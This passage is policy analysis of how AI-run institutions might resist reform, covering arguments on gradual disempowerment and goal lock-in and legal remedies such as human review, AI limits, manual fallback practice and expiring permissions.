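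Britain's reform of 1832 was peaceful, but the beneficiaries of the old system nearly blocked it. The House of Lords, some of whose members controlled seats in the Commons, rejected a reform bill in October 1831, and rioters burned part of Bristol. The Lords gave way the next June, after the king agreed to create enough new members to outvote them.

Germany, Japan and Byzantium needed a disaster before they reformed, while Justinian and the British reformers needed somebody who could overrule the people with most to lose. These cases probably overstate what reform usually takes, because history books rarely mention an agency that quietly fixes a bad rule. They are more useful for judging what would still work if AI ran the institutions. A lost war could still discredit a government, but riots would threaten it less if it had AI to predict and suppress them.

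### When one repair weakens another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that pressure from other parts of society will be enough to correct one that stops responding to people. States regulate companies, and public opinion influences states, but they argue that the same connections can spread harm just as easily. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

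They also argue that using one system to repair another can just move the problem from one to the other. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy what they need again, so the economy appears to be serving them. But they now depend for their income on a state that no longer needs their taxes, so they have little leverage if it neglects them. Giving the state power over what AI companies publish, to protect culture, creates a similar danger. Giving voters more power over the state may not solve the problem, since AI could by then have changed what voters believe.

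This argument shows that a repair can backfire, but not that it usually will. The tobacco example can be used against it, because researchers, courts and governments eventually overcame the industry's influence. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. Courts and journalists also corrected the Australian and Dutch welfare agencies. Each time, the correcting institution still had a good deal of independence from the one at fault. Kulveit and colleagues' case is strongest where AI changes every institution at once, including the ones that correct the others.

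### Could AI make an institution's goals permanent?

Institutions have always drifted, if only because their members die and their successors read the founding documents differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could stop this drift. They think an institution could pursue nearly any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if the world's main powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

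The argument relies on the fact that computers can copy information exactly. Suppose an institution stores its goals in five places, and each copy has a 1% chance of damage in a year. If it replaces damaged copies every year by following the majority, the chance that most copies are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 100,000, and more copies would make it smaller. A written goal can still be ambiguous, so the institution could also store the AI system that first interpreted it. Centuries later, it could restart that system and ask whether a new policy fits the original intention. If the AI officials in charge had drifted from that intention, the institution could replace them with fresh copies.

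Such an institution would not have to be harmful. If its founders told it to keep adjusting to what people need, it would stay responsive. The danger is that founders may instead write down what people want in a particular year. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns that a system with the values of 2026 could be working against people's wishes by 2050. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a subtler possibility, in which AI assistants hold their users to past values. The users' wishes then change more slowly, and so do the institutions that follow those wishes. These institutions could have a response coefficient close to 1, because they would adjust fully to wishes that had almost stopped changing.

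Even if exact copying preserves an institution's goals, the laws and software that carry them out might become too tangled to work, as *Will World Government Rot?* would predict. Advanced AI might be able to rewrite both, but each rewrite could change the goals. Rivals are another difficulty. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values. One might conquer the others, or they might have to compromise, which would change what each of them does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid much of this problem by assuming that the main powers agree at the start, which may be the least likely part of the scenario. Their argument is better as a warning about what would be technically possible than as a forecast.

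The same techniques could do harm in an ordinary agency over far less than a million years. A welfare office, for example, could keep applying the rules of 2026 for 50 years, with no new generation of officials to question them.

### Remedies and the incentives against them

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason people have to evade it. Such limits could still keep a single agency repairable, and governments have already adopted some.

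The most common remedy is a right to a human decision on appeal. Since 2018, European Union data protection law has given people some right to human review when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. French law is stricter and forbids public authorities to decide an administrative appeal by automated means alone. Britain loosened its rules in 2025, allowing organisations to automate more decisions as long as people could still ask for a human to step in. Agencies have an incentive to limit human review because reviewers' time costs money, and the expense matters more as people use AI to write longer and more frequent appeals. An agency can obey the letter of such a law while giving each reviewer only a minute per case and the AI's own summary to read.

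Some laws limit what AI may decide. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses since February 2025, including predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from a personality profile. In California, a health insurer can't let AI alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary; a qualified clinician has to make that decision. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control. None of these laws stops an office from automating most of its ordinary work. Competition discourages wider limits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies could be those where people have the least influence.

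Citizens could also have their own AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep up with the AI systems institutions use. No country appears to guarantee its residents such an advocate by law. The UAE's planned assistant, Mira, will help people ask for services, but it will belong to the government they are asking. Agencies that already struggle with AI-written requests have little reason to pay for advocates that would produce more. A company that sold AI to both the agency and the applicants would also have a conflict of interest, since the agency would be by far the bigger customer.

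Institutions commonly keep the ability to work manually where a failure could kill people or bring down a bank. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Resuming was fairly easy because the Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. Since January 2025, European banks and insurers have had to keep tested plans for leaving the suppliers of their most important computer services. No law seems to require a welfare or tax office to practise deciding cases without AI.

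Practice would not cost much. An office with a million cases a year could decide 1% of them by hand, at half an hour each, with about three full-time staff. Taking over the whole caseload would need nearly 300, so practice would preserve the knowledge, but the staff could not replace the AI. Even three salaries are easy to cut when the AI has never failed, and the benefit might come only after the minister who funded the practice had left.

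Expiry dates deal most directly with people who block change. Those who benefit from a system can normally keep it by preventing a vote against it, but if an agency's permission to use AI lapses every five years, they have to win a vote to renew it. Colorado passed a general law of this kind for its state agencies in 1976, and dozens of American states followed, though some later gave up because the reviews took so much work. No law appears to make an agency's power to delegate decisions to AI expire. The nearest equivalent dates from April 2025, when the White House budget office told federal agencies to stop any high-impact use of AI that didn't meet minimum safeguards within a year, though officials can grant waivers.

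Legislators would be tempted to renew such permissions without looking closely, because a review takes time and wins few votes. They might also have no real choice. If the southern care agency had dismissed its last human scheduler, a vote against renewal would leave 101 people without visits, in addition to the 19 who never had any. Legislators could realistically let a permission expire only if the agency had kept enough skilled staff, or a second supplier, to take over the next morning.
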